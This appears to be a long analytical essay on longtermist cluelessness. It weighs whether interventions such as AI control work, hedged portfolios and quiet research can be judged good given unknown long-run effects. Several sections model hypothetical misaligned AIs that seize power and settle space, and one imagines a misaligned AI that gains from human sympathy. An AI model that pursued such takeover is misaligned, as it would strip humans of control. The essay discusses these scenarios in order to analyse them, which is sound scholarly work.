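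A commenter on his essay found the digital minds example implausible. For the campaign to backfire in this way, an AI must be misaligned, human sympathy must be useful to it, and it must succeed partly because of that sympathy. The commenter argued that if people have searched hard for more plausible dangers and found none, that is evidence that there are none. The commenter also thinks people are too gloomy about the far future and too fond of contrived stories in which good intentions backfire.

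A campaigner who has searched carefully for dangers and found none should worry less than one who hasn't looked, but this applies most strongly to the kinds of danger that people know how to look for. The complaint about gloom partly supports DiGiovanni, because it implies that people notice a skewed selection of considerations. It conflicts with his argument only if we know that the gloomy bias outweighs biases in the other direction.

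### Categories too coarse to value

The other ground would remain even if the list of possibilities were complete. A complete list is easy to make, because in every possible future humans either keep control of AI or don't, but it is hard to say how valuable each of these categories is.

The campaigner could divide the categories further, but each would still leave out most of what she needs to know and so would, in effect, need a catch-all of its own. She could ask whether people can tell which programs are conscious, whether the public sympathises with them, and whether misaligned AIs cooperate with those who treat them well. These three yes-or-no questions give eight categories, but twenty would give more than a million, so she can examine only a few questions. The answers also omit important details. For example, if misaligned AIs are more cooperative towards people who treat them well,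 the campaign might make conflict less likely, but its value depends on how much more cooperative they are, which a yes-or-no answer doesn't specify.

People don't suspend judgement about everyday decisions, even though these also involve unknown possibilities. DiGiovanni says a person can trust that a sandwich won't kill her because she understands how sandwiches affect people and has a long record of eating them safely. He thinks our intuitions can account for what we've missed when we either understand the mechanism well or have a record of success with similar problems. We have neither when we judge an action's total effect on the universe.

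Michael Dickens, who defends best guesses, points out that next year's world politics will be unprecedented in many ways, and that we still trust forecasters with good track records. Once we accept evidence from cases that aren't quite the same, he sees no barrier to forming credences about the far future, even if they are much less reliable. DiGiovanni agrees that the difference is one of degree, and draws the line by asking, as he usually does, whether a comparison depends on arbitrary choices.

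That answer defines the line but doesn't help much in finding it. A plan to cut a country's nuclear arsenal over the next decade is less familiar than a sandwich but more familiar than the settlement of space. Two people could agree on DiGiovanni's test and still disagree about which side of the line the plan falls on. His case is clearest when the effects after that decade matter far more than the good done during it, as longtermists think they do.

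### The record of reversals

DiGiovanni also argues that if people trying to improve the far future have kept finding considerations that change whether an intervention looks good or bad, they probably haven't found the last one. Greaves and MacAskill, who reject his conclusion, give the example of hypothetical longtermists in the Middle Ages, who might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by force, without realising how much good science would do.

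His real examples include the early warnings about AI, which helped start the companies that now compete to build it. He adds that writing about misaligned AI is now in the text developers use to train new models, where it might also do harm. One critic replied that people had known of the danger. Bostrom named the attention hazard in 2011, and the critic remembered hearing in 2015 that Yudkowsky's research institute was doing net harm in this way. On this account, the people who issued warnings made the ordinary mistake of misjudging a risk they knew about.

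DiGiovanni answered that they knew about the risk only in outline, and gave it too little weight because they couldn't see the specific ways it would come about. This may well be true, but if lacking the details is enough to count as unawareness, almost any misjudged risk would be an example of it.

Views on technological progress have changed direction more than once. Faster progress seems to have been good for people in the past. People who feared that AI would arrive before anyone could control it then had a strong reason to want some progress slowed down. Others have since argued that faster AI could reduce humanity's total exposure to catastrophe, though one of them, Nick Beckstead, found that the answer depended heavily on figures that are very hard to estimate. These changes are good evidence that conclusions in this field are fragile, but not that an earlier view was wrong, because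 nobody has shown which of the three is right.

The critic also asked for a case in which people had been confident that something was good until one new fact made them confident that it was bad. DiGiovanni suggested campaigns against eating beef. People who give up beef may eat more chicken instead, and it takes more than a hundred chickens to supply as much meat as one cow, so a campaign meant to reduce the number of animals suffering on farms may increase it. This is the clearest of the reversals, because one can count the animals. But it concerns animals alive now, and the critic recalled reading about the problem in a 2007 post.

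DiGiovanni says that equally clear reversals are rare in longtermism because most longtermists were never very confident about the far future. That explanation is fair, but clear reversals are the most persuasive kind of evidence in the record, and there are few in the field where he needs them. In the critic's experience, the search for considerations that could cause such reversals had slowed. Effective altruists at recent conferences seemed to be discussing more precise versions of the ideas they had discussed in 2016.

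The list of reversals is also a biased sample, because people remember arguments that changed their minds and forget many that didn't. Without a count of both, nobody can say how often a new consideration changes the conclusion.

Even a reliable count would not be enough. Suppose an intervention looks good today, and each major discovery has some chance of reversing the verdict held at the time. The table shows the probability that the intervention still looks good after several discoveries.

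| Further discoveries | Each verdict has a 20% chance of reversal | Good verdicts have a 40% chance, bad ones 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 60% |
| 2 | 68% | 40% |
| 3 | 61% | 30% |
| 4 | 56% | 25% |

If good and bad verdicts are equally fragile, reversals weaken today's verdict but never make the opposite verdict more likely than today's. A longtermist could then accept many past mistakes and still think her current view is slightly more likely to be right than wrong. If good verdicts are more fragile, two more discoveries are enough to make the intervention more likely to look bad than good. A handful of disputed cases can't show which assumption is closer to the truth, and DiGiovanni's argument depends more on our not knowing this than on the number of reversals.

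### A model of AI safety work

DiGiovanni applies these ideas to a real intervention, AI control, which means developing safeguards that prevent AI systems from doing serious harm even if they are misaligned. He supposes that nearly all the long-run value of this work comes from its effect on which of four outcomes occurs. In three of them, one group locks in its values and then settles space: relatively benevolent humans, relatively malevolent humans, or rogue AIs that have taken power from humans. The fourth outcome, "other", is the catch-all.

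The value of the work is the change it makes to each outcome's probability, multiplied by the value of that outcome and added up over all four. The changes sum to zero, because any probability one outcome loses goes to the others. On DiGiovanni's scale, a future under rogue AIs is worth between 0 and 1.

| Outcome | Change in probability | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI | −0.020 | 0.7 | −0.0140 |
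| Benevolent humans | +0.010 | 2.0 | +0.0200 |
| Malevolent humans | +0.001 | −0.2 | −0.0002 |
| Other | +0.009 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0 | | +0.0058 |

The rogue AI row is negative because the work makes a future with some value less likely. The gain from benevolent humans outweighs that loss, so the work does good overall. If a future under benevolent humans is worth only 0.2, however, its contribution falls from 0.0200 to 0.0020 and the total falls to −0.0122. The work then does harm, even though it still reduces the risk of an AI takeover by two percentage points, as intended.

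DiGiovanni gives two more pairs of calculations, each starting from different figures. Every pair changes one assumption and reverses the sign.

| Assumption that changes | Favourable total | Unfavourable total |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolent humans' future is worth 2.0, or 0.2 | +0.0058 | −0.0122 |
| The work lowers the risk of rogue AI by 0.005, or raises it by 0.005 | +0.0005 | −0.0045 |
| Benevolent humans gain 0.002 of probability, or 0.0004 | +0.0010 | −0.0003 |

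The first row is a failure of outcome robustness, because the goal is worth less than it seemed. The others are failures of implementation robustness. In the second row, the work increases the danger it was meant to reduce. In the last row, the work reduces the risk of rogue AI as planned, but most of that probability shifts to "other" outcomes, which are worse than rogue AI under this pair's assumptions.

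### Reasonable or merely possible?

All these figures come from inputs that DiGiovanni calls "wild guesses". He lets the value of a benevolent human future range from 0.2 to 2, a malevolent one from −0.5 to 0.1, and "other" outcomes from −0.2 to 1.5. He assumes the work changes the probability of rogue AI by somewhere between −0.02 and +0.01. He says the arbitrariness of these numbers is the point, since nobody has reason to choose narrower ranges.

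A critic can accept that no single number is justified and still argue for a narrower range, or ask for a reason to believe that the extremes can occur together. As *The Learning Trap* says of simulations, no toy model can establish whether our understanding is coarse enough to make options incomparable. DiGiovanni's calculations show that certain numbers would reverse the sign, but we need a separate argument to show that a reasonable person should take those numbers seriously.

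In the first calculation, the work does good if a benevolent human future is worth more than 1.42, about twice the value of the rogue AI future. The threshold is this high because only half of the probability taken from rogue AI goes to benevolent humans, and nearly all the rest goes to "other" outcomes worth nothing. If benevolent humans gained that share too, the threshold would fall to about 0.75, only slightly above the value of the rogue AI future. Whether the work does good therefore depends as much on the guess about side effects as on the guess about human values.

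The harmful version is also harder to believe than either of its extreme values alone, because it requires the relatively benevolent humans to create a future worth less than a third of what AIs would create after seizing power. DiGiovanni takes this seriously because humans might be unusually stubborn about philosophy, or might reflect less than AIs would before fixing their values for good. But if rogue AIs would do well partly because they had learned from human thought, the same thought should help benevolent humans too. For simplicity, he assumes that the details of one outcome give no evidence about the details of another. A critic who can show that the values tend to rise and fall together could exclude some of the harmful combinations without claiming to know any value precisely.

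Some combinations must be excluded in any case. DiGiovanni calculates the change in the probability of malevolent human control from the other three changes, so that the four sum to zero. Freely combining the extremes of his ranges would imply that AI control could shift this probability by 4.6 percentage points in either direction, more than twice its largest effect on the probability of AI takeover, which it is meant to prevent. In his own examples, the shift is at most half a percentage point.

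A further example of his makes things easier for the longtermist. Suppose everyone agrees that benevolent humans are better than rogue AI, and that rogue AI is better than malevolent humans. An intervention moves 10% of the probability from rogue AI to benevolent humans and only 1% from rogue AI to malevolent humans. If *B*, *R* and *M* are the values of the benevolent, rogue and malevolent futures, the intervention is worth

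0.10 × (*B* − *R*) − 0.01 × (*R* − *M*)

With *B* at 1, *R* at 0.5 and *M* at −0.5, this comes to 0.05 − 0.01, or +0.04. With *B* at 0.51, it is 0.001 − 0.01, or −0.009. The intervention can therefore do harm in expectation even though it is ten times more likely to produce the better result than the worse one. This happens whenever the gap in value between rogue AI and malevolent humans is more than ten times the gap between benevolent humans and rogue AI.

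That condition is hard to meet. If we draw the three values uniformly at random from the ranges in DiGiovanni's model and keep only the draws in the agreed order, the intervention does harm in about 4% of them. The loss is never more than 0.015, while the gain can reach 0.2. DiGiovanni would object that uniform draws are an arbitrary choice, and under the maximality rule one reasonable harmful case is enough to block a ranking. But the calculation shows how much the conclusion depends on that rule when the harmful cases are few and mild.

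The calculation in which safety work raises the risk of rogue AI is harder to dismiss. It doesn't require benevolent humans to do worse than rogue AIs, and people concerned about AI safety have helped to speed up AI development. That history gives some reason to think the next project could add half a percentage point to the danger, though it doesn't show that it will. People have also already thought of this danger, so a longtermist who wanted to rule it out could study how particular kinds of research affect AI companies, but no study can list what is in the catch-all.

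## Replies that unknown effects cancel or can be extrapolated

Greaves and MacAskill suggested in 2025 that a person can treat everything she hasn't thought of as one more possible state of the world, a catch-all, and give it a probability and a value. They think unawareness raises no problem beyond ordinary uncertainty.

Suppose she gives the catch-all a probability of 10% whether or not she intervenes. In the futures she has thought of, the intervention gains 2 units of value on average. If *D* is what it gains or loses in the other futures, its expected value is

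0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × *D*

This is negative if *D* is below −18. Greaves and MacAskill don't explain how to choose *D*, and she needs a reason to prefer one figure to another. Longtermists have offered several reasons. *D* might be zero on average, it might be similar to the gain she already expects, history might show that it is positive, or remote effects might be too improbable for it to matter.

### Unknown effects that cancel

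If she has no idea which way the unknown effects point, she has no more reason to expect harm from them than benefit, so *D* should be zero. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares argues similarly that someone who expects surprises but doesn't know their direction should expect her credence to move more in future, but shouldn't change it now. In discussing the people whose existence depends on our actions, MacAskill says the chance of harm "cancels out" against the chance of doing more good than expected, which leaves the effects we can estimate.

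DiGiovanni answers that discovering a new effect is likely to upset the balance among those still unknown. If a campaigner for digital minds discovers a new way her campaign could do harm, she also learns something about the considerations she hasn't found yet. This may give her reasons to be both more pessimistic and more optimistic about them, but those reasons are unlikely to be exactly equal in strength.

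Unknown good and bad effects may still cancel in expectation before any evidence arrives, even if the first piece of evidence is certain to upset that balance. Someone who knows nothing about a bent coin can reasonably give heads a probability of one half. If she starts by treating every possible bias as equally likely, she should raise that probability to two-thirds after one toss lands heads, or lower it to one-third after tails. These two possible revisions average to one half, so she has no reason to change her estimate before the toss.

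The sceptics have a better argument, which is that longtermists already have some evidence about the effects they have missed. They have learned, for example, that warnings can attract attackers and that safety research can improve products. Robi Rahman, commenting on DiGiovanni's summary of his own argument, took this as good news, because if discoveries show which way people's estimates are biased, people can correct the estimates and act on them. DiGiovanni replied that the discoveries suggest corrections in several directions, and that their combined effect is ambiguous.

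A single discovery can support opposite corrections. Suppose the campaigner has found one harmful consideration. If she treats it like the toss of the bent coin, she should expect two-thirds of the rest to be harmful too. If she instead thinks there are ten considerations, five on each side, then only four of the remaining nine are harmful, and the discovery should make her more optimistic about the rest. The exact even split is artificial, but people who search hard for dangers may well find most of them early.

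Cancelling therefore works best for effects about which there is no evidence. In *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, Richard Chappell calls such effects "simply silent", so there is nothing to weigh against a visible benefit such as a saved life. He accepts that the answer is less straightforward when people can see considerations but can't weigh them. For example, clearing a forest to build factory farms might reduce the number of insects, and so perhaps reduce suffering overall. A longtermist who sets *D* to zero in a case like this is making a judgement about conflicting evidence. Whether she may do so depends on the earlier dispute about best guesses, which the appeal to symmetry doesn't settle.

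### Known considerations as a sample

A less ambitious reply treats the known considerations as a sample of all considerations. The sample may be biased, but if nobody knows of a bias strong enough to reverse the conclusion, *D* should have the same sign as the known effects. DiGiovanni again objects that we can't assume the biases cancel out.

The reply can still hold despite some bias, however. In the earlier example, the campaigner knew of seven considerations in favour of her campaign and three against. Most of all the considerations, known and unknown, would still favour it unless she was more than 2.3 times as likely to notice a favourable one as an unfavourable one. If she knew of eleven in favour and nine against, a factor of just over 1.2 would reverse the majority. Extrapolation is therefore more trustworthy when the known considerations mostly point the same way and people with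 opposite motives have looked for others.

Counting considerations works only if they are about equally weighty. A sample of ten people gives a poor estimate of average wealth in a country where a few billionaires own most of the money, because it will probably miss them all. Longtermists think a few considerations, such as how space settlement turns out, may matter more than all the others together. In that case, even an unbiased sample of ten considerations could easily give the wrong sign for the overall effect.

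*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* proposes a broader kind of extrapolation, which Chappell calls "Value Correlation". On this view, an action's visible short-run value is evidence about its long-run value, so an action that looks good now is more likely to do good than harm in the long run. His examples are saving a life and helping people pursue their own goals. He allows many exceptions, and compares the principle to the common-sense expectation that the future will be like the past.

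A commenter on the essay pointed out that humanity's visible effect on farmed animals is terrible, and presumed that Chappell did not favour human extinction for that reason. If he does not, he must treat the principle as one consideration to be weighed among many.

Suppose long-run effects are typically a million times as large as short-run ones, and the correlation between the two is only 0.001, on a scale from −1 to 1. On the simplest model, each unit of visible good then predicts 1,000 units of long-run good, which makes the principle appealing. Its weakness is that a correlation of −0.001 would instead predict a loss of 1,000 units, and researchers can't tell which correlation is right. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing either from zero at the usual significance level, they would need about 8 million actions with known long-run results, and they don't know the long-run results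 of any action.

Common sense suggests that actions with good short-run effects tend to have good long-run effects too, and it is hard to think of a general reason why the opposite would be true. But this principle supports a malaria charity more than most longtermist work, because saving a child from malaria has clear short-run value, while a paper on how to control AI systems may have almost none to extrapolate from.

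### The altruist of 1800

Brian Tomasik imagines someone in 1800 trying to do as much good as possible. This person could not have foreseen nuclear weapons or AI, but might have guessed that world peace, philosophical reflection, wisdom and institutions that benefit everyone would be important. Tomasik thinks promoting these may have been close to the best choice then and may still be among the best options now. If broad strategies worked then despite unforeseen developments, they may work again.

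DiGiovanni thinks this success is weak evidence, because its causes may not matter much on a cosmic scale. Human welfare since 1800 has depended mainly on economic and social forces and on human biology, so peace and reflection were likely to help. The total value of the future may depend more on how superintelligent AI systems settle space, and we can't tell from the period since 1800 whether the same strategies would improve that.

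Even the verdict on the past two centuries is open to doubt. The science and economic growth that peace encouraged also made factory farming possible, so the verdict depends on how much animals count. Tomasik also chose his list with hindsight. A fair test would include everything that well-meaning people promoted in 1800 in the name of wisdom and civilisation, such as religious missions and empire. Greaves and MacAskill imagine medieval longtermists who might have spread Christianity by force, and they too would have thought they were promoting wisdom.

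Broad strategies could still plausibly do better than detailed plans, since people who live in peace and think carefully are more likely to notice their mistakes. One commenter on DiGiovanni's summary gave this as their main reason for doubting his conclusion. They had considered the proposed dangers of promoting wisdom and cooperation, such as commitment races, in which rivals hurry to bind themselves to threats before the others do, but doubted that these could outweigh the obvious benefits. Nobody has measured the dangers or the benefits, so the example of 1800 supports broad strategies over narrow ones but doesn't establish that they improve the whole future.

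DiGiovanni suggests a more systematic way to learn from experience. Researchers could compare how well forecasting methods perform in fields where people have often discovered considerations that overturned their conclusions and in fields where such discoveries are rare. Some methods might stay more accurate than others as these discoveries become more frequent. This would be better evidence than a single favourable example, although it would still come from problems much smaller in scale than the long-term future of the universe.

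### Simple arguments and simple rules

Paul Christiano gives a different reason for relying on the effects people can see, which is that every step in an argument could be wrong. If each step is 80% likely to be right, a one-step argument is right 80% of the time and a ten-step argument only about 11% of the time. Effects that people can predict only through a long argument therefore deserve little weight, and strategies with a simple case for them should do better.

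DiGiovanni agrees that any particular remote effect is less likely than a direct one, but expects remote effects to matter a great deal collectively because there may be so many of them. For example, an action might have three possible direct effects, each with three possible further effects, and so on, where each link has a 50% chance of holding.

| Steps from the action | Probability of each effect | Number of possible effects | Expected number that occur |
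|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 3 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 25% | 9 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 3% | 243 | 7.6 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 59,049 | 58 |

In this example, remote effects matter more with distance because their number grows faster than their probability falls. If each link had a 30% chance, the expected number of effects would fall from 0.9 at the first step to 0.35 at the tenth, and Christiano would be right to concentrate on the direct effects. He could also be right if the many remote effects averaged out, but that is the argument from symmetry and has the same limits.

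Simplicity may not settle the question even among direct effects. Faster economic growth makes people richer and happier. It also leads them to eat more meat, which increases suffering on farms. Both arguments are simple, but one supports faster growth and the other counts against it.

David Thorstad and Andreas Mogensen argued in 2020 that people who are clueless about the distant future can choose by heuristics, simple rules that ignore much of the available information. Such rules sometimes predict better than a complicated model, which may fit random noise in past data. DiGiovanni answers that an action doesn't necessarily have better total consequences because a rule favours it, so the rule's supporters must explain why it tracks those consequences. Statisticians can test whether a model is too complicated by trying it on data they held back, but no such data exist for the far future.

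One entrant in the EA Forum's competition tried to defend simplicity without such a test. In the entry's example, a box holds 100 balls, each red or blue, and a gambler has seen 99 of them, all red. If simple patterns are more likely than complicated ones, the last ball is red with probability above 99%. If every arrangement of colours was equally likely to begin with, the probability is still 50%. The entrant thinks the gambler may act on the first assumption for practical reasons, because the second gives no guidance.

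This works for the gambler because, if the second assumption is true, betting on red is no worse than betting on blue. A longtermist also has to allow that the simple arguments may be systematically misleading, in which case following them does harm. The entrant also assumes that the difference in total value between two actions is usually about as small as the range of welfare one person might experience. That would justify ignoring speculative harms from bednets, but it would also count against the enormous speculative benefits that are the main reason for longtermist work.

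### The charge of radical scepticism

Chappell's *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* compares DiGiovanni's argument to radical scepticism, the view that we can't know whether the external world or the past exists. Nobody can refute radical sceptics from premises the sceptics accept, but most philosophers don't conclude that we should give up our beliefs. Chappell also distinguishes difficult questions, which someone may still answer after further study, from questions we are clueless about, on which he says nobody could realistically reach a reasonable judgement however carefully they investigated.

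This overstates what the sceptics claim. DiGiovanni says that people with far more evidence and better models of the universe might be able to compare some actions, though he thinks both would be very hard to get. His reasons for doubt, such as skewed samples of considerations and categories too coarse to value, are specific to judgements about total consequences, so they give no reason to doubt that the external world exists.

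In the comments on Chappell's essay, a critic imagined an "Anti-Richard" who has the same evidence as Chappell but judges that starting a nuclear war would be good, perhaps because the survivors would be more peaceful. The critic asked why anyone should trust Chappell's judgement over Anti-Richard's. Chappell replied that no neutral procedure could settle this, and that one could equally ask why we trust past experience instead of expecting the opposite of what it suggests. He said people have to judge which arguments are more credible.

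He is right that all reasoning depends on some judgements that one can't prove to a determined opponent. But people who expected the opposite of what experience suggests would soon run into trouble, while someone with bad judgement about the next billion years would never find out. The comparison with radical scepticism shows that disagreement alone is no reason to suspend judgement, but not that judgements about the far future are reliable.

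### Where ordinary decisions end

Richard Ngo objects that people making everyday decisions also lack precise models and overlook many possible outcomes, and he asks why these limitations should make anyone clueless only about the good of the universe. DiGiovanni replies that comparisons of impartial good depend on arbitrary choices about missing details, while everyday comparisons don't.

Jim Buhler's short story *The Train to Arbitraryland* (2026) explores which decisions would pass that test. Each station is a decision, and passengers try to get off before the train enters a country where people's preferences are no better justified than the opposite ones. The first decision is to refrain from pressing a button that is certain to cause human extinction. The next is to stop a superintelligent AI from trying to kill everyone, which is less certain to be good, because humanity might survive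 the attempt and be better prepared afterwards. The third is to stop a group of bioengineers from trying the same thing, though they are more likely to fail. Much later, the passengers consider persuading the US government to spend more on preventing nuclear proliferation, which might alarm rivals or distract attention from AI.

Each decision is only slightly less clear than the one before, and the character who gets off early can't say exactly where the border is. Buhler uses the first stations to reject what he calls unconditional cluelessness, the view that nobody in any imaginable situation could be justified in preferring one action on impartial grounds. This doesn't rule out expansive cluelessness, the view that people today can't justify such a preference in nearly any situation they actually face. He thinks DiGiovanni means expansive cluelessness.

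A commenter objected that the button is an easy case only because its description includes the long-run result. If the button were merely labelled as causing a catastrophe, the passengers would have to work out the consequences. This limits what imaginary cases can prove. The vague border is also less of a problem for the sceptics than it may seem, because people who stay on the train can't locate it either.

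### Giving to the poor or taking a holiday

DiGiovanni's claim that no two actions are comparable, if taken literally, would be refuted by a single counterexample. In the EA Forum's discussion thread in August 2026, a participant suggested one, the choice between giving 10% of their income to GiveDirectly, a charity that gives money to very poor people, and taking a nice holiday. The participant expected to be among the richest 5% of people in the world, so the money would do much more for the recipients. They could imagine the gift doing harm, for example if economic growth in poor countries eventually led to a world war, but found no plausible probability function that made such harms likely enough to matter.

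Buhler offered two less fanciful stories. The gift might increase the suffering of farmed animals by more than it helps people, or it might slightly increase the population, speed up progress and so raise the risk from AI. The participant partly answered the first by noting that they too would eat less meat if they had less money.

The second is harder to dismiss because even a minute rise in extinction risk would outweigh the direct benefit, as with Mogensen's two charities. The participant can be certain of that benefit and still be unable to rule out so small an increase. They need a reason to think that the gift lowers the risk at least as much as it raises it, or a reason to leave such effects out of the decision.

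Vasco Grilo proposed a starker choice between killing the 100 people expected to do most to reduce uncertainty about comparing actions and giving them $10 million that someone would otherwise spend on torture. DiGiovanni agreed that it would be very hard to deny that we should choose the grants all things considered, but he denied that total consequences justify this preference. When another participant asked whether he had ever done anything that total consequences justified him in preferring to an alternative, DiGiovanni said he thought not.

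His position is consistent, but many people will find it easier to reject one of his premises than to accept that impartial concern for everyone's welfare gives no reason to prefer grants to murder and torture. Rejecting a premise is a reasonable response to the universal claim. The trouble for longtermists is that moral rules against cruelty can explain why Grilo's choice seems so obvious, and those rules don't apply to most of the choices longtermists face. DiGiovanni himself compares trying to prevent AI misalignment with studying a branch of philosophy that has no altruistic value, and he thinks the first is clearly preferable only if its total consequences are better.

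The participant who proposed the holiday example reached a similar conclusion. They still thought some actions were comparable, but the week's debate had moved them towards interventions whose near-term effects they considered clearly beneficial.

### Weighing everything anyway

Other longtermists accept the demand to count every consideration and think reducing extinction risk still looks good. DiGiovanni cites Carl Shulman, Matthew Adelstein and Joe Carlsmith as having argued this, even after allowing for remote and speculative effects. Shulman also rejects any argument that gives imprecise credences a special status, because he thinks making credences coarser leads to worse decisions and predictions.

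This is the most direct reply, since it does not require unknown effects to cancel or to be small. DiGiovanni thinks its supporters need to spell it out much more carefully. To do so fully, they would have to state how much of the future's value lies in outcomes nobody has described, and how badly an intervention could do there before its total effect became negative. In the example with *D*, the intervention could lose up to 18 units in the unknown futures and still be worthwhile, because those futures had a probability of only 10%. If their probability were 50%, any loss greater than 2 units would make the intervention harmful, and 2 units is also the gain she expects in the futures she knows about.

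## Interventions offered as exceptions

Some longtermists accept that most interventions could easily backfire but argue that a few kinds are safer. In *Doing good while clueless*, Griffes names five: understanding what matters, improving governance, improving foresight, reducing existential risk (the risk of extinction or a comparable permanent loss), and building capacity (gathering resources for later use). He compares humanity's position to a journey through space with an incomplete map. *Quick takeaways from Griffes' Doing good while clueless* objects that he doesn't explain why we should think we have an incomplete map rather than no map at all.

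### Acting before a lock-in

A lock-in event expected soon, such as a permanent AI takeover, looks like an ideal target for intervention. People only have to predict the effect of their work over years instead of millennia, and later events are unlikely to erase what they achieve. DiGiovanni considers targeting such events one of the strongest strategies in theory.

A longtermist intervention would work best against a danger that people understand well. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit Earth in 20 years, deflecting it would come close to implementation robustness. Engineers know the mechanics, NASA has already moved an asteroid, and observers could check whether the deflection had worked. The main remaining doubt would be whether humanity's survival is good.

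An AI takeover is a much harder target. Nobody has experience of shaping the values of a superintelligent system, and superforecasters have misjudged even near-term AI progress, so an event may be near without being predictable. Changing the likelihood of one lock-in event may also change the likelihood of others. For example, safeguards that keep AI systems obedient might help a small group of people seize permanent control, and that side effect would last as long as the intended benefit.

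DiGiovanni also doubts outcome robustness here, because we can only coarsely describe futures such as "benevolent humans settle space". A longtermist might answer that the strategy is still worth a bet, since little is lost if the future turns out to be too chaotic to influence. DiGiovanni replies that the danger is locking in something worse.

### Hedged portfolios

If a project has a side effect that may be harmful, a second project might offset it. Michael St. Jules proposed this in *Hedging against deep and moral uncertainty* (2020). In one of his examples, raising the price of fish may lead people to eat more chicken, and vice versa, but raising both prices could reduce the consumption of both.

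A longtermist portfolio could work the same way. Suppose an alignment project has a direct benefit of 3 units but speeds up AI by a month, while a campaign for mandatory safety tests has the same direct benefit but slows AI down by a month. Nobody knows whether faster AI is good or bad, so *x*, the value of speeding it up by a month, could be anything from −10 to 10.

| Value of *x* | Alignment project (3 + *x*) | Testing campaign (3 − *x*) | Both |
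|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −7 | 13 | 6 |
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 10 | 13 | −7 | 6 |

Each project alone is incomparable with doing nothing, but the pair is worth 6 on every probability function.

Side effects rarely cancel this exactly. If the campaign slows AI by *k* months, the pair is worth 6 + (1 − *k*) × *x*, which is positive across the whole range only if *k* is between 0.4 and 1.6. So the donor has to know roughly how large the two side effects are relative to each other. She also has to know that the direct benefits are real and that no other side effects could outweigh them. A hedge can't offset a danger she hasn't identified, so the catch-all remains.

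Even with a perfect hedge, the maximality rule does not require funding both projects. The pair is better than doing neither, so the rule forbids doing nothing. But adding the campaign to the alignment project is worth 3 − *x*, which may be negative, and the rule still permits either project alone. If another donor has already paid for the alignment project, the rule gives no reason to add the campaign. St. Jules similarly thinks consequentialists must reject an option that some portfolio beats on every plausible view. He also advises choosing a portfolio that beats doing nothing on every such view, but says this is more of a personal preference.

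His main example divides ten units of money among work on human poverty, farmed animals and wild animals. The poverty work helps people by 100 to 200 for each unit spent, but its effect on farmed animals ranges from −300 to 50. Spending one unit on poverty, four on farmed animals and five on wild animals leaves all three groups better off, people by at least 10 and farmed and wild animals by at least 50 each.

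A commenter pointed out that if one can add these effects on a common scale, at least one of the projects must be good by itself. Here, that is the wild animal work, which gains at least 100 for wild animals and loses at most 10 for each of the other groups. A donor could fund that alone, but the commenter asked how anyone could be confident about its worst case. St. Jules accepted the point about his example and suggested that hedging could still help if the projects' uncertain effects were linked, as they are in the AI example. It could also help someone who can't compare the welfare of different species.

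He adds that people needn't always hedge immediately, because they or others may be able to repair the harm later. DiGiovanni objects that some harm will be irreversible by then, and that the people in charge may not share the values of those who caused it.

### Gaining influence for one's values

One response is to make it more likely that the people in charge share one's own values. The future should go better by those values if more of its powerful agents hold them, and this seems true however events unfold. There is therefore a good case that the strategy is outcome-robust, at least for someone who trusts her own values enough to want them to prevail.

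Obvious ways to gain influence include movement building, campaigning for particular values and seeking a role in how governments and companies develop AI. DiGiovanni objects that "power" is too coarse a target. A group's long-run power depends on its access to advanced AI, its influence over governments, how readily its ideas spread, its bargaining strength and its protection from catastrophe. Increasing one of these may reduce another. For example, he says, helping the United States win the race to build advanced AI might strengthen liberal democratic values but also raise the risk of misalignment.

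People who seek power for a cause usually gain some, but AI safety advocates also helped create the companies now racing to build AI. A group can become much more influential while the problem it cares about gets worse, so conspicuous methods of seeking power lack implementation robustness.

Quieter methods avoid much of the backfire risk because they need not attract rivals or spread dangerous information. A longtermist can save money, form ties with influential people who already have very similar priorities, and do research that she shares only selectively.

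### Learning instead of resting

The case for quiet research is strong even for someone with imprecise credences. The earlier AI safety project gains 10 units or loses 8, and its probability of backfire, *q*, ranges from 0.3 to 0.7. Suppose free research could reveal in advance whether the project would backfire. The donor would then fund it only if it was going to work. This policy has an expected value of 10 × (1 − *q*), which is between 3 and 7. Unlike funding the project without the research, it is better than doing nothing for every value of *q* in that range.

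Less informative research also can't leave her worse off in expectation than doing nothing, provided that it is free and has no side effects. For this to hold, she has to update every function in her representor on the evidence and fund the project only if it then has a higher expected value than doing nothing on all of them.

In the EA Forum discussion thread, K. Kirdan finds it strange that trying to become less clueless should be no better justified than acting at random. Learning works in broadly similar ways in many fields, and Kirdan sees no reason why impartial altruism should be the exception where knowing more is dangerous. Resting is a natural comparison because it also has little direct effect on the world. Someone who never rested would learn badly, but some mix of learning and resting should be better than only resting.

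Lewis suggests studying questions such as how population size affects technological progress. This may be harder to find out than how many children bednets save, but it matters far more to the total effect of a donation. He thinks such questions are extremely hard but not completely intractable, so further work on them should improve our estimates more than further work on the number of children saved.

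Kirdan concedes that imprecise credences complicate the argument, because new information can widen a range of probabilities, an effect called dilation. Suppose a fair coin has landed unseen, and a bet wins 3 units on heads and loses 2 on tails, so its expected value is 0.5. Someone then tells the bettor whether "the coin landed heads" and an unrelated claim have the same truth value. If her credence in the unrelated claim ranges from 10% to 90%, her credence in heads now has the same range, whichever answer she hears. The bet's expected value now ranges from −1.5 to 2.5, so she may turn it down. If she expects to do so, she has a reason to pay to avoid the information.

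However, dilation is a threat only to people who start with a clear preference that they could lose. If the sceptics are right that no two interventions are comparable, a longtermist has no such preference among them, so dilation gives her little reason to avoid learning.

### What could go wrong with quiet work

DiGiovanni answers that a better-informed successor may still do something worse by our standards. If someone spends an evening thinking about which interventions are robust instead of about virtue ethics, different strategies may come to mind later, and she may attempt one that is worse than what she would otherwise have done. He thinks such risks seem trivial only because we picture our future selves as perfectly coherent extensions of our present ones. Kirdan replies that future selves need only be similar enough to our present ones for the decision to be justified.

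Saving money has a clearer downside, because some opportunities don't last. DiGiovanni imagines that other people copy the saver and fail to fund an urgent project that would have done a lot of good. But waiting can also make money more useful. A commenter on *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* (Vinding, 2026) observes that some software projects that needed large teams a few years ago now need only a fraction of the resources. Still, anyone who would have benefited from earlier spending may have died by then.

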